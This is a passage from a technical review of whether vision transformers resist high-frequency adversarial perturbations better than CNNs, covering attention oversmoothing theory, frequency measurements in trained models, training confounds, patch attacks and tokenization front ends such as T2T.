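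If the largest score is 1, attention can be only mildly uneven, since no token can give more than 3.7 per cent of its weight to any one token, compared with 0.5 per cent under uniform attention. As the scores grow, the square root approaches 14, and the value matrix would need a norm below about 0.07.

But the bound is loose, so exceeding these thresholds doesn't mean that differences persist. If all scores are zero, every token receives the same plain average and the differences vanish in one round, yet the square root in the bound equals 1. In the two-token example, the square root is about 1.18, while the alternation shrinks to 0.4. Meeting the threshold also doesn't prove that the layer acts as a filter. A value matrix with a small norm shrinks the mean along with the differences, and filtering depends on how much the differences shrink relative to the mean.

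### What residual connections change

A ViT adds the output of attention to its existing tokens through a residual connection. In the two-token example, (1, 1) becomes (2, 2) and (1, −1) becomes (1.4, −1.4). The alternation now grows, but more slowly than the mean.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed that a residual connection adds 1 to the factor in their bound. The factor is then always above 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any shrinkage. They still called it "inevitable that high-frequency components are continuously diluted" in deeper ViTs, arguing that the residual connection amplifies the mean and the differences equally.

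Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, disputed this. They analysed a simplified transformer that repeats one attention layer with a residual connection, and found that its learned weights decide whether it smooths or sharpens. The relevant weights are the value matrix multiplied by the projection matrix, which follows it. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a direction that it does not turn. If h is an eigenvalue of this product and a is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix, the layer multiplies the corresponding component of the tokens by

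1 + h·a

In the two-token example, a is 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the alternation. With h = 0.5, the layer multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the alternation by 1.2, which smooths the input. With h = −0.5, it multiplies the mean by 0.5 and the alternation by 0.8. Both shrink, but the alternation grows 1.6-fold relative to the mean, and would grow about 280-fold over twelve such layers. Photo editors sharpen pictures similarly, by subtracting a blurred copy from the original.

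For the general case, Dovonon and colleagues proved that if all the eigenvalues h are positive, the tokens become increasingly alike as layers are added. If all of them lie between −1 and 0, a component other than the mean eventually dominates and the tokens stay different. If the signs are mixed, the outcome depends on which component grows fastest. Without the residual connection, the tokens always become more alike, which agrees with the 2022 theorem. The proof assumes that the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are real, although they can be complex, but its conclusions for all-positive and all-negative h hold without that assumption.

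Research on graph neural networks, which average information over connected points, supports the same view. *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (2025) proved that the distribution of the learned weights affects how fast the points become alike, but only if there is a residual connection.

In *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023) treated the tokens as points of such a graph. They replaced the attention matrix A with w₀I + w₁A + w_K·Aᴷ, where I leaves the tokens unchanged and the model learns the three coefficients. This combination smooths if the coefficients are positive and sum to 1, but it can sharpen if some are negative. An ordinary attention layer with a residual connection already has the first two terms, with w₀ = 1 and the value weights in place of w₁.

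The 2022 theorem is therefore correct about attention alone, but it doesn't determine whether a trained ViT filters out high frequencies, which has to be tested empirically.

### Measurements in trained models

Park and Kim measured how each layer affects the frequencies in a model's internal representation. The 196 tokens of an image form a 14 by 14 grid, so taking the same entry from every token gives a small picture called a feature map. They applied the Fourier transform to these maps, averaged the amplitudes over all entries, and compared the logarithm of the amplitude at the highest frequency with that at zero frequency. They did this after every layer, using the whole test set.

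Attention layers almost always lowered the high-frequency amplitude relative to the zero-frequency amplitude, except in the early part of the ViT, where they raised it. The MLP layers, small networks that process each token separately, raised it. In PiT and Swin, two transformers with other layouts, attention layers also generally lowered the relative amplitude and MLP layers raised it.

An MLP processes each token separately, but it can still raise high frequencies across tokens. For example, if it applies a threshold, two tokens with values just below and just above the threshold can end up with very different values. Attention can therefore act as a low-pass filter in most layers even if the whole network does not. Park and Kim themselves cautioned that the softmax proof does not guarantee that complete attention blocks behave as low-pass filters.

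When Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed the residual connections from a trained 12-layer DeiT-S, the differences between tokens decayed exponentially. In the intact model, the share of the representation that differed between tokens also fell in the deeper layers, and it fell faster in a 24-layer version. They had predicted this pattern, but these results don't establish whether it is inevitable.

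Dovonon and colleagues found a counterexample when they tracked the ratio of HC to DC through several trained models. The tokens became more alike with depth in four models trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a tiny ViT trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The table shows how each type of layer changed the ratio, including layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the attention and MLP layers.

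| Model | Attention | MLP | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.165 | +0.425 | −0.073 |
| ViT-S | −0.123 | +0.175 | −0.126 |
| ViT-B | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.157 |
| DeiT-B | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.338 |
| ViT-L | +0.008 | +0.624 | −0.364 |
| DeiT3-L | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.811 |

Attention lowered the ratio in five of the six models and left it almost unchanged in ViT-L. MLP layers raised it in every model except DeiT3-L. These results, obtained with a different measure, broadly confirm what Park and Kim found, but the exceptions show that the architecture does not guarantee either effect.

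The eigenvalue theory fits these models less well. Dovonon and colleagues reported that the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights in trained vision models tend to be negative, which should favour sharpening, yet attention in most of the models smooths. This mismatch could arise because the theory describes the limit of infinitely many identical layers, leaves out MLP layers and layer normalisation, and makes a firm prediction only if all the eigenvalues have the same sign. The researchers also found that negative weights in layer normalisation can reverse a layer's effect by flipping the sign of the attention input.

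They tested the theory more directly by training models with eigenvalues restricted to one range. On CIFAR-100, restricting them to between −1 and 0 changed the attention layers' effect on the ratio from −0.165 to +0.418, as predicted. On ImageNet, the same restriction left the effect slightly negative, at −0.048, while restricting the eigenvalues to positive numbers made it slightly positive, at +0.043. Both signs are the opposite of the prediction. The weights can therefore control smoothing in a real ViT, but not reliably.

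Some researchers treat accuracy gains as evidence that attention smooths too much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues split each attention matrix into a plain average and a remainder, and let the model learn how much to amplify the remainder. This raised the accuracy of DeiT-S on ImageNet from 79.8 to 80.7 per cent. The model learned to amplify the remainder, more strongly in deeper layers. Newer designs use the same idea. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) subtracts the attention filter from an all-pass filter to get a complementary high-pass filter. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses the same split into an average and a remainder.

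But extra smoothing can help just as much. *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) added a module after the attention step that mainly blurs the attention output across neighbouring tokens. DeiT-S again improved from 79.8 to 80.7 per cent. The module also included a normalisation step and a few edge-preserving filters, so blurring may not account for the whole gain. In a simpler test on Swin, however, a fixed blur followed by the same normalisation raised accuracy from 81.2 to 81.5 per cent. If amplifying differences between tokens and blurring them both improve accuracy, the gain from amplifying them can't show that attention removes too much high-frequency information.

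### Frequency across tokens and frequency across pixels

All these measurements concern how values change from token to token, a scale that hardly overlaps with that of the pixel-to-pixel perturbations Shao and colleagues studied.

A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so a row of 14 tokens can represent at most 7 cycles per image width, or one cycle every two patches (32 pixels). A row of 224 pixels can represent up to 112. In the filtered attack, the "low-frequency" part of the perturbation contained waves of up to about 16 cycles per width, so every wave the token grid can represent would have counted as low-frequency.

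Faster waves become part of each token's contents when the model divides the picture into patches, because a token is computed from all the pixels in its patch. For example, a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, such as 10, 12, 10, 12, fits exactly eight times across a 16-pixel patch. It therefore looks the same in every patch and contributes the same vector to every token. Averaging the tokens leaves that vector unchanged, so the fastest pattern the pixels can hold becomes part of the mean over tokens, the one component that attention always preserves.

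Averaging neighbouring tokens can, however, weaken a slightly slower wave. If the wave completes seven and a half cycles in each patch, it starts the next patch upside down, so its contribution changes sign from token to token. The table shows four waves on a 224-pixel image.

| Cycles per image width | Repeats every | Cycles per patch | Contribution to neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 pixels | 0.5 | Opposite |
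| 98 | 2.29 pixels | 7 | Identical |
| 105 | 2.13 pixels | 7.5 | Opposite |
| 112 | 2 pixels | 8 | Identical |

Aliasing occurs when samples are so far apart that a fast wave produces the same sequence of values as a slow one. Qian and colleagues argued that cutting an image into patches subsamples it and causes aliasing in ViTs. But a token has hundreds of entries, unlike a single sample, so waves of 7 and 105 cycles can produce different token vectors even though both alternate across the grid. Averaging neighbouring tokens weakens both waves but leaves waves of 98 and 112 cycles unchanged. Unlike a low-pass filter, this averaging removes some pixel frequencies throughout the spectrum and keeps others.

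What a token contains also depends on where the patch boundaries fall. If the grid moves by 8 pixels, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels appears inverted in each patch. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, shifted the grid by half a patch in each direction and averaged a model's predictions over the four positions. When the model labelled every pixel in street scenes, this modestly raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 52.9 to 53.5 per cent.

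Averaging over tokens could still protect a ViT against some fine noise, because random pixel noise differs from patch to patch and its contributions to different tokens partly cancel. This effect depends on the noise being independent between patches rather than on its frequency. Averaging 16 tokens with equal weights would reduce independent noise to a quarter of its strength. Noise made of broad waves is nearly the same in neighbouring patches, so it would remain if the attention is mostly local. This fits the finding that ViTs tolerate high-frequency noise better than low-frequency noise. A ResNet also averages its features over the whole image, but only at the end, after many layers have processed the noise.

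An attacker can avoid this cancellation by choosing a fine pattern that repeats in every patch, or one whose contributions to the important tokens all point in the same direction. A perturbation also changes the attention scores and therefore the attention weights, which the calculations above hold fixed. Averaging is therefore a more plausible explanation for robustness to random noise than to adversarial perturbations.

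### Where fine detail can be read out

If attention removed fine pixel patterns from the representation, information about them should disappear with depth, especially at the highest frequencies. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) provides a way to check this in three trained ViTs: two versions of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on images alone.

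They converted 10,000 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, divided the frequencies of each into 12 bands, and calculated each band's share of the image's energy, leaving out average brightness. They then tried to predict these shares from the model's internal representation at several depths, using a linear predictor (a weighted sum of the representation's entries) fitted on 80 per cent of the images. They measured how accessible each band was by the correlation between predicted and true shares on the remaining images. They repeated the procedure with 10,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

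The table gives the correlation averaged over all 12 bands, as a range over the two datasets.

| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.52–0.54 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 0.38–0.42 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |

Accessibility rose steeply up to the middle of the network in every band, including the highest. It then fell by 17 to 27 per cent by the last layer, with a similar drop in every band. A low-pass filter acting on pixel frequencies would have produced a steady decline concentrated in the upper bands.

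The DINOv2 results are especially informative because Kitessa and Zhao's predictor received only the mean of the model's patch tokens at the middle and last layers, yet could still estimate the energy in every band. Even if attention made all the tokens identical, the component that remained could carry information about fine pixel patterns.

Kitessa and Zhao took the low values at the patch embedding, the step that first turns patches into tokens, as a sign that this step acts as a low-pass filter. The low values are weak evidence for this. The embedding is linear, so swapping a pattern's bright and dark pixels reverses its contribution to the tokens but leaves its energy unchanged. A linear predictor therefore can't recover energy properly at this stage, even if the tokens contain every detail of the picture. Averaging the tokens also discards any pattern that changes from patch to patch.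 Part of the rise towards the middle layers probably reflects computation that makes information already in the tokens easier to read.

The measure is also coarse. A representation could record that a photograph contains a lot of fine texture without recording the texture itself. The study therefore shows that information about fine detail survives attention, though not necessarily the detail itself. Kitessa and Zhao also did not alter the attention layers, so they cannot say which part of the network caused the rise or the fall.

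*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) adds an intervention in a different kind of model, one that passes visual tokens into a language model. The researchers applied a low-pass filter across the grid of visual tokens inside the language model, removing only the highest frequencies. In one of the designs they compared, this clearly reduced performance on reading text and charts and had less effect on general questions about images. The model was therefore still using differences between neighbouring tokens after several layers of attention.

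### How much of the premise survives

Attention smooths differences between patches in most of the trained ViTs that researchers have examined, so the premise is partly true. The early layers are an exception, however, and the MLP layers counteract the smoothing. But in the filtered attack, the gap between ViTs and ResNets appeared in patterns finer than about 14 pixels. The low-pass theorem can't explain that gap, because some of the finest pixel patterns pass through the averaging unchanged.

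Self-attention could still contribute indirectly, for example by cancelling noise that differs between patches or by changing which features the model learns. The patch embedding could also contribute, since it determines how strongly each pixel pattern enters the tokens. A CNN has no equivalent single step that turns 256 pixel positions into one vector.

Researchers could use the restricted eigenvalues of Dovonon and colleagues to test directly whether smoothing across tokens makes ViTs robust. They could train two ViTs with the same patch embedding and data, one with smoothing attention layers and one with sharpening layers, check that the layers differ as intended, and attack both models with high-frequency perturbations. If smoothing makes ViTs robust, the smoothing model should lose less accuracy.

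## Whether architecture or training explains the robustness gap

Shao and colleagues compared models that different designers had trained separately, so a ViT's advantage over a CNN could come from its architecture or its training. In experiments that control for training, the answer depends on whether the models face adversarial attacks or shifted data, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training photographs, such as blurred pictures or sketches.

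### What differs between released models

The plain ViTs in Shao and colleagues' main comparison were pre-trained on about 14 million images before final training on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. The ordinary ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S were trained only on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 was also larger than the ResNet-50, with 87 million parameters (learned numbers) compared with 25 million.

Transformers and ResNets also usually use different optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, adapts the step size for each weight, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for ResNets, uses one step size for all. Transformer recipes add strong augmentation, which alters the training images. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Between layers, ResNets typically apply the ReLU activation function, which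 turns negative numbers into zero and has a sharp corner there, while transformers typically apply GELU, which is a smooth curve. Some ViTs also learn by distillation from a CNN.

Shao and colleagues argued that pre-training was not responsible for the gap, because two CNNs with even more pre-training were no more robust. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, these CNNs had accuracies of 8.1 and 6.5 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. But they were pre-trained on different images and by a different method from the ViTs, so the result doesn't show how the ViTs' own pre-training affected their robustness.

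### Corrupted and partly hidden photographs

The early case for architecture came largely from tests without adversarial attacks. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen compared ViTs with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, after similar pre-training. One of their tests was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. It is scored by mean corruption error (mCE), which measures a model's error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an early CNN, so lower is better. ViT-L/16 scored 45.45, while a somewhat larger BiT model scored 58.27.

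When Paul and Chen blacked out square regions covering half of each image, the ViT classified 60.4 per cent correctly and the BiT 52 per cent. The models scored 83 and 79 per cent on the intact images, so about half of that difference existed before the masking. The researchers acknowledged that the two families used different optimisers and that only the ViTs used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

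Their results also show how much the training data matters. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone classified 8.6 per cent of them correctly, while one pre-trained on the larger dataset classified 21.7 per cent correctly.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) reported a much larger difference in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They blacked out randomly chosen 16 by 16 pixel patches. With half of the image blacked out, DeiT-S was 70 per cent accurate, while a ResNet-50 of about the same size was 0.1 per cent accurate, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

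This can't be a general property of CNNs, because the BiT model kept 52 per cent with half of the image hidden. The shape of the mask probably matters. Naseer and colleagues' black squares line up with the transformer's patches, so every remaining token comes from intact pixels. For a CNN, the same mask adds artificial edges throughout the image. DeiT is also usually trained with CutMix and random erasing, which get a model used to missing regions.

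Augmentation also had a large effect on robustness to corrupted images. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 54.6, compared with 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, lowered the error to 65.3, closing about half of the gap without changing the architecture.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), the best-controlled of these early studies, compared ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on the same data at three dataset sizes. With ImageNet alone, the ViTs were less robust to corruption than ResNets of comparable size. With about 13 million images, most ViTs were more robust, and with 300 million their advantage grew. The ViT architecture therefore improves robustness to corruption only with enough pre-training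 data.

Under small adversarial perturbations (PGD with a limit of one grey level), by contrast, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, even when trained on ImageNet alone. Larger pre-training sets also made models more robust, contrary to what Shao and colleagues concluded. However, the attack was fairly weak. It took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

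### Matched training on shifted data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove these confounds. They trained a DeiT-S without distillation and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The models had 22 and 25 million parameters and clean accuracies of 76.8 and 76.9 per cent, respectively. They then trained the ResNet with the transformer's full recipe, and afterwards searched for the combination of optimiser, schedule and augmentation that suited the ResNet best.

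The table shows the results on three kinds of shifted data. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in a photograph but keeps the shapes.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
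| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Better training closed more than half of the gap between the ResNet and DeiT-S on corrupted images but only about a third on ImageNet-A. Teaching the ResNet to imitate DeiT-S did not close the rest. Bai and colleagues concluded that the remaining advantage came from "self-attention-like architectures".

Two of the same researchers soon helped overturn the claim about self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained all their small models with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They also made their CNNs more like transformers by having the first layer cut the image into 16 by 16 patches, enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to up to 11 by 11, and removing most of the activation and normalisation layers.

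Patches alone reduced one CNN's corruption error from 50.1 to 44.3, close to the 42.8 of DeiT-S, but also lowered the CNN's accuracy on clean images by 1.2 percentage points. With all three changes, each of the four CNNs did better than DeiT-S on all four sets of shifted data. The best had a corruption error of 40.9 and classified 35.2 per cent of sketches correctly, compared with 29.1 per cent for DeiT-S.

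The researchers chose the CNNs' filter sizes and layer positions by trial but did not tune DeiT-S this way, so the CNNs' small lead on corrupted images may overstate their robustness. The main result doesn't depend on that lead. With training held constant, architecture does affect robustness to shifted data, but the architectural features that help don't require self-attention. The large effect of patches also suggests that a ViT's patch embedding may contribute to its robustness.

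In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared models pre-trained on the same large version of ImageNet but let each family keep its own training recipe, arguing that a shared recipe can put either family at a disadvantage. They criticised Bai and colleagues for shortening DeiT's usual training and dropping some of its augmentation. But Bai and colleagues had repeated their test with the full 300 epochs, and DeiT-S still did better on corrupted images, with an mCE of 42.8 against 50.3.

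The next table gives some of Pinto and colleagues' results as percentages of images classified correctly. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of the ImageNet classes.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x3 | CNN | 387 | 27.1 | 47.0 | 34.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 196 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
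| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |

ConvNeXt-B did better than ViT-L/16 on all three sets with less than a third of the parameters, while ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were nearly equal. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between CNNs and transformers. Their figures suggest that much of the gap Paul and Chen saw came from comparing transformers with an older CNN.

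The choice of trained model matters even within one design. Paul and Chen reported that ViT-L/16 was 4.3 times as accurate as BiT-R101x3 on ImageNet-A, but the same two designs differ by a factor of only 1.7 in this table. Differences in the released weights or in how the researchers prepared the images could explain the discrepancy.

### Matched training under attack

Pinto and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so the main evidence from matched models on such attacks comes from Bai and colleagues. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, their DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1 per cent and their ResNet-50 17.8 per cent. They used all 50,000 test images, so chance does not explain the difference. But each model still had its own optimiser and augmentation in this test, so differences in training might explain it. At a radius of 4/255, about 16 times as large, both models' robust accuracy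 fell to zero.

They then trained both models adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255. With its usual ReLU activation, the ResNet reached 26.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5 per cent for DeiT-S. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, the ResNet also reached 35.5 per cent. A smooth function may help because adversarial training depends on gradients, and ReLU's gradient changes abruptly at zero.

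Even in this experiment, the training recipes did not fully match. The ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. DeiT-S's training also collapsed until the researchers introduced its augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. With the CNN's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 percentage points of robust accuracy under PGD. Changing the activation function closed the gap, but that function is as much a part of the network's design as of its training. The experiment therefore shows that a CNN can be trained to be as robust as a ViT without self-attention, but it doesn't explain why the two differ after ordinary training.

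### One design under several training methods

Several of Shao and colleagues' models share the ViT-B/16 design, so comparing them is a useful way to test the effect of training. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a radius of 0.001, in per cent.

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Pre-training on 14 million images | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
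| DeiT-B | ImageNet only, strong augmentation | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | As DeiT-B, with a CNN as teacher | 81.8 | 55.6 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | ImageNet only | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| Swin-S | ImageNet only | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet only | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |

The models in the first four rows differ almost only in training (the distilled model has one extra token), yet their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 20.4 to 59.8 per cent. This 39-percentage-point range is wider than the 24-point gap between ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S. Distillation from a CNN doubled DeiT-B's robust accuracy.

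Sharpness-aware minimisation produced the most robust model. At each training step, it finds the small change to the weights that raises the error most, then updates the weights to reduce the error at that worst point, so the trained network's error stays low when its weights shift slightly. Shao and colleagues pointed out that this resembles adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the image. The model had neither a large pre-training set nor strong augmentation, so a ViT can withstand small attacks without either. But the comparison includes no CNN trained this way, so the 59.8 per cent can't yet count as an advantage of transformers.

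The size of the gap also depends on the attack. Under PGD, ConvNeXt-S is only 6.5 points behind ViT-B/16, and Shao and colleagues concluded that modern CNN designs help to close the gap. Under AutoAttack it is 24 points behind, so PGD evidently missed many perturbations that fool ConvNeXt. Its lead over the ResNet-50 under AutoAttack is small enough to be due to chance.

It missed even more for Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. Swin-S uses self-attention throughout but is less robust than the ResNet under AutoAttack. Self-attention is therefore not enough to make a model robust.

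Shao and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, which does not depend on finding a good attack. The method makes many noisy copies of an image, cleans them with a separate denoising network and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide margin, then with high probability no change below a certain size can alter it. At the smallest size tested, certified accuracy was 63.5 per cent for DeiT-S, 51.6 for ConvNeXt-S and 45.8 for a ResNet-50. All three were trained only on ImageNet, so extra training data cannot explain the transformer's lead. But the researchers found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet, so the denoisers may account for part of the difference.

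### Damaged and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, showed that one architecture can be more robust than another to some patch changes and less robust to others. They trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with identical settings, then changed only some of the 196 patches in each image. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images misclassified after the change out of those both models had originally classified correctly.

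When natural corruptions such as noise or blur damaged 96 patches, the fooling rate was 7.4 per cent for DeiT and 18.2 per cent for the ResNet. When an attacker could set the pixels of a single patch (about 0.5 per cent of the picture) to any values, the rate was 61.5 per cent for DeiT and 30.6 per cent for the ResNet.

Gu and colleagues traced both results to attention. The attention weights depend on the image, so the model can give a damaged patch little weight and rely on the others. An attacker can exploit this by designing a patch that gets a very high attention score. If one patch has a score of 8 and the other 195 have a score of 0, the softmax gives that patch 94 per cent of the weight, and its contents dominate every token that attends to it in this way.

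To test this explanation, the researchers divided all the attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example, halving the scores reduces the patch's share from 94 to 22 per cent. The change made the ViTs harder to fool with adversarial patches and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4 per cent, about the same as the ResNet's. These results are good evidence that attention causes the weakness. The evidence that attention also protects against natural damage is weaker, because it rests on maps of where the model attends, with no comparable experiment.

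The attack works best when the adversarial patch lines up with the model's patch grid. Placing it at random, so that it overlapped several of the model's own patches, lowered DeiT's fooling rate from 61.5 to 47.9 per cent, which was still higher than the ResNet's.

Bai and colleagues obtained a different ranking with an attack that assembles patches from a library of textures. Under this attack, DeiT-S was 47.7 per cent accurate and their ResNet-50 was 19.7 per cent accurate, but training the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1 per cent. Augmentation explains that gap, but Gu and colleagues' models differed in robustness even though they had the same augmentation. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found ViTs weaker than CNNs against an attack aimed at attention, and reported that the ranking depends on how densely and how strongly the attacker alters each patch.

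### How much of the gap remains

In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, ViT-B/16 was 27 percentage points more robust than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the gap was smaller but inconsistent. DeiT-B led ConvNeXt-S by 4.5 points, while the smaller DeiT-S led it by 14. Bai and colleagues compared a transformer and a convolutional network matched for size, data and clean accuracy, and the transformer led by 4.3 points. Most of the original gap disappears in this closest comparison, and differences in augmentation or optimiser could explain the rest. With adversarial training and the same activation function, there was no gap.

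Recent work mostly accepts this conclusion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Bai and colleagues' finding that transformers are not inherently more robust under unified training. It notes that such comparisons are largely empirical and do not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. *In Transformer We Trust?* goes further, stating that CNNs can match or outperform ViTs under strong attacks such as PGD. Its example is again ResNet-50 against DeiT-S, neither of which represents its family's current models.

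Bai and colleagues measured overall robustness without separating frequencies, so a ResNet and a ViT with the same robust accuracy could still be vulnerable to perturbations at different frequencies. Their result weakens the claim that ViTs are harder to fool than CNNs, but it leaves open whether ViTs respond less to fine detail.

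## Adding tokens and convolutions that capture fine detail

The fourth premise is that modules which help a ViT learn fine local patterns raise its clean accuracy but lower its robust accuracy. Experiments mostly support the claim about clean accuracy. The effect on robust accuracy can be positive or negative, depending on the type of module, the strength of the attack and the training method.

### Edges and patch boundaries

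*LeViT* (2021), which describes a transformer built for speed, points out that the patch step of a ViT is itself a convolution. The filters are 16 by 16 pixels and move 16 pixels at a time, so the patches they cover don't overlap.

How a ViT represents an edge therefore depends on where the edge falls. Suppose the brightness rises from 10 to 12 at the boundary between two patches. One token describes a uniform patch of 10s and the next a uniform patch of 12s, so the edge appears only as a difference between the two tokens. If the edge moves 8 pixels to the right, a single token contains all of it. The model has to learn from examples that these are the same edge, while a CNN's small, overlapping filters respond to it in much the same way wherever it is.

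Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Tokens-to-Token ViT* that cutting images into separate patches leaves ViTs unable to model edges and lines, so they need many more training images than CNNs. They visualized the internal features of two models and found edges, lines and textures in ResNet-50 but mostly whole objects in ViT-L/16. However, they had enlarged the images to 1,024 or 2,048 pixels on each side, which leaves little detail at the scale of a few pixels. Shao and colleagues copied this method, so their visualization has the same weakness. The claim that ViTs are "unable" to model edges and lines is also too strong, because a token in the Base model has room for every pixel value in its patch. More plausibly, separate patches make local structure harder to learn from a limited number of images.

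### Tokens built from overlapping windows

To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues proposed the tokens-to-token (T2T) module, which replaces the single cut with three rounds of overlapping cuts. The first round uses windows of 7 by 7 pixels that overlap by 3 pixels, so a new window starts every 4 pixels. Each window becomes a token of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. A small transformer layer mixes these tokens and outputs 64 numbers for each.

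The module then puts the tokens back in their original positions, which gives a coarser "image" with 64 values at every point. It cuts this image into windows of 3 by 3 points that overlap by 1, and joins the nine tokens in each window end to end to make one new token. After another small transformer layer, it repeats the cut. If h is the width of the image, k the width of the window, s the overlap and p the padding added at each border, the new width is

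(h + 2p − k) / (k − s) + 1, rounded down

For the first cut, with 2 pixels of padding, this is (224 + 4 − 7)/4 + 1 = 56.25, or 56.

| Cut | Window | Overlap | Grid of tokens | Number of tokens | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 × 7 pixels | 3 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 147 |
| Second | 3 × 3 tokens | 1 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 576 |
| Third | 3 × 3 tokens | 1 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 576 |

Apart from what attention brings in from elsewhere, each final token draws on an area 31 pixels wide, which overlaps the next area by 15 pixels. The module builds tokens differently from an ordinary ViT but ends with the same number, 196.

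Yuan and colleagues trained the same 14-layer transformer with different front ends. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 79.5 per cent without the T2T module and 81.5 per cent with it. Replacing the module with three convolutional layers of the same window sizes and spacing gave 80.8 per cent. All three models had about 21 million parameters, so the comparison is good evidence that both kinds of front end raise clean accuracy.

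The complete T2T-ViT also has more but narrower layers than the original ViT. That change alone raised a plain ViT from 78.1 to 79.0 per cent, so comparing T2T-ViT with the original ViT doesn't isolate the effect of the module.

### Convolutional front ends

A convolutional stem shrinks the picture in stages instead of cutting it into patches at once. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used a stem with four layers that each halve the width and height. The picture goes from 224 pixels across to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, which again makes 196 tokens. The stem increases a small ViT only from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters.

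Shao and colleagues tested a model with a much larger convolutional front end. This model, ViT-B/16-Res, is a hybrid of the type Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced. It makes its tokens from the feature maps of a ResNet-50, so many convolutional layers process the image before the first attention layer does.

### The 2021 comparison

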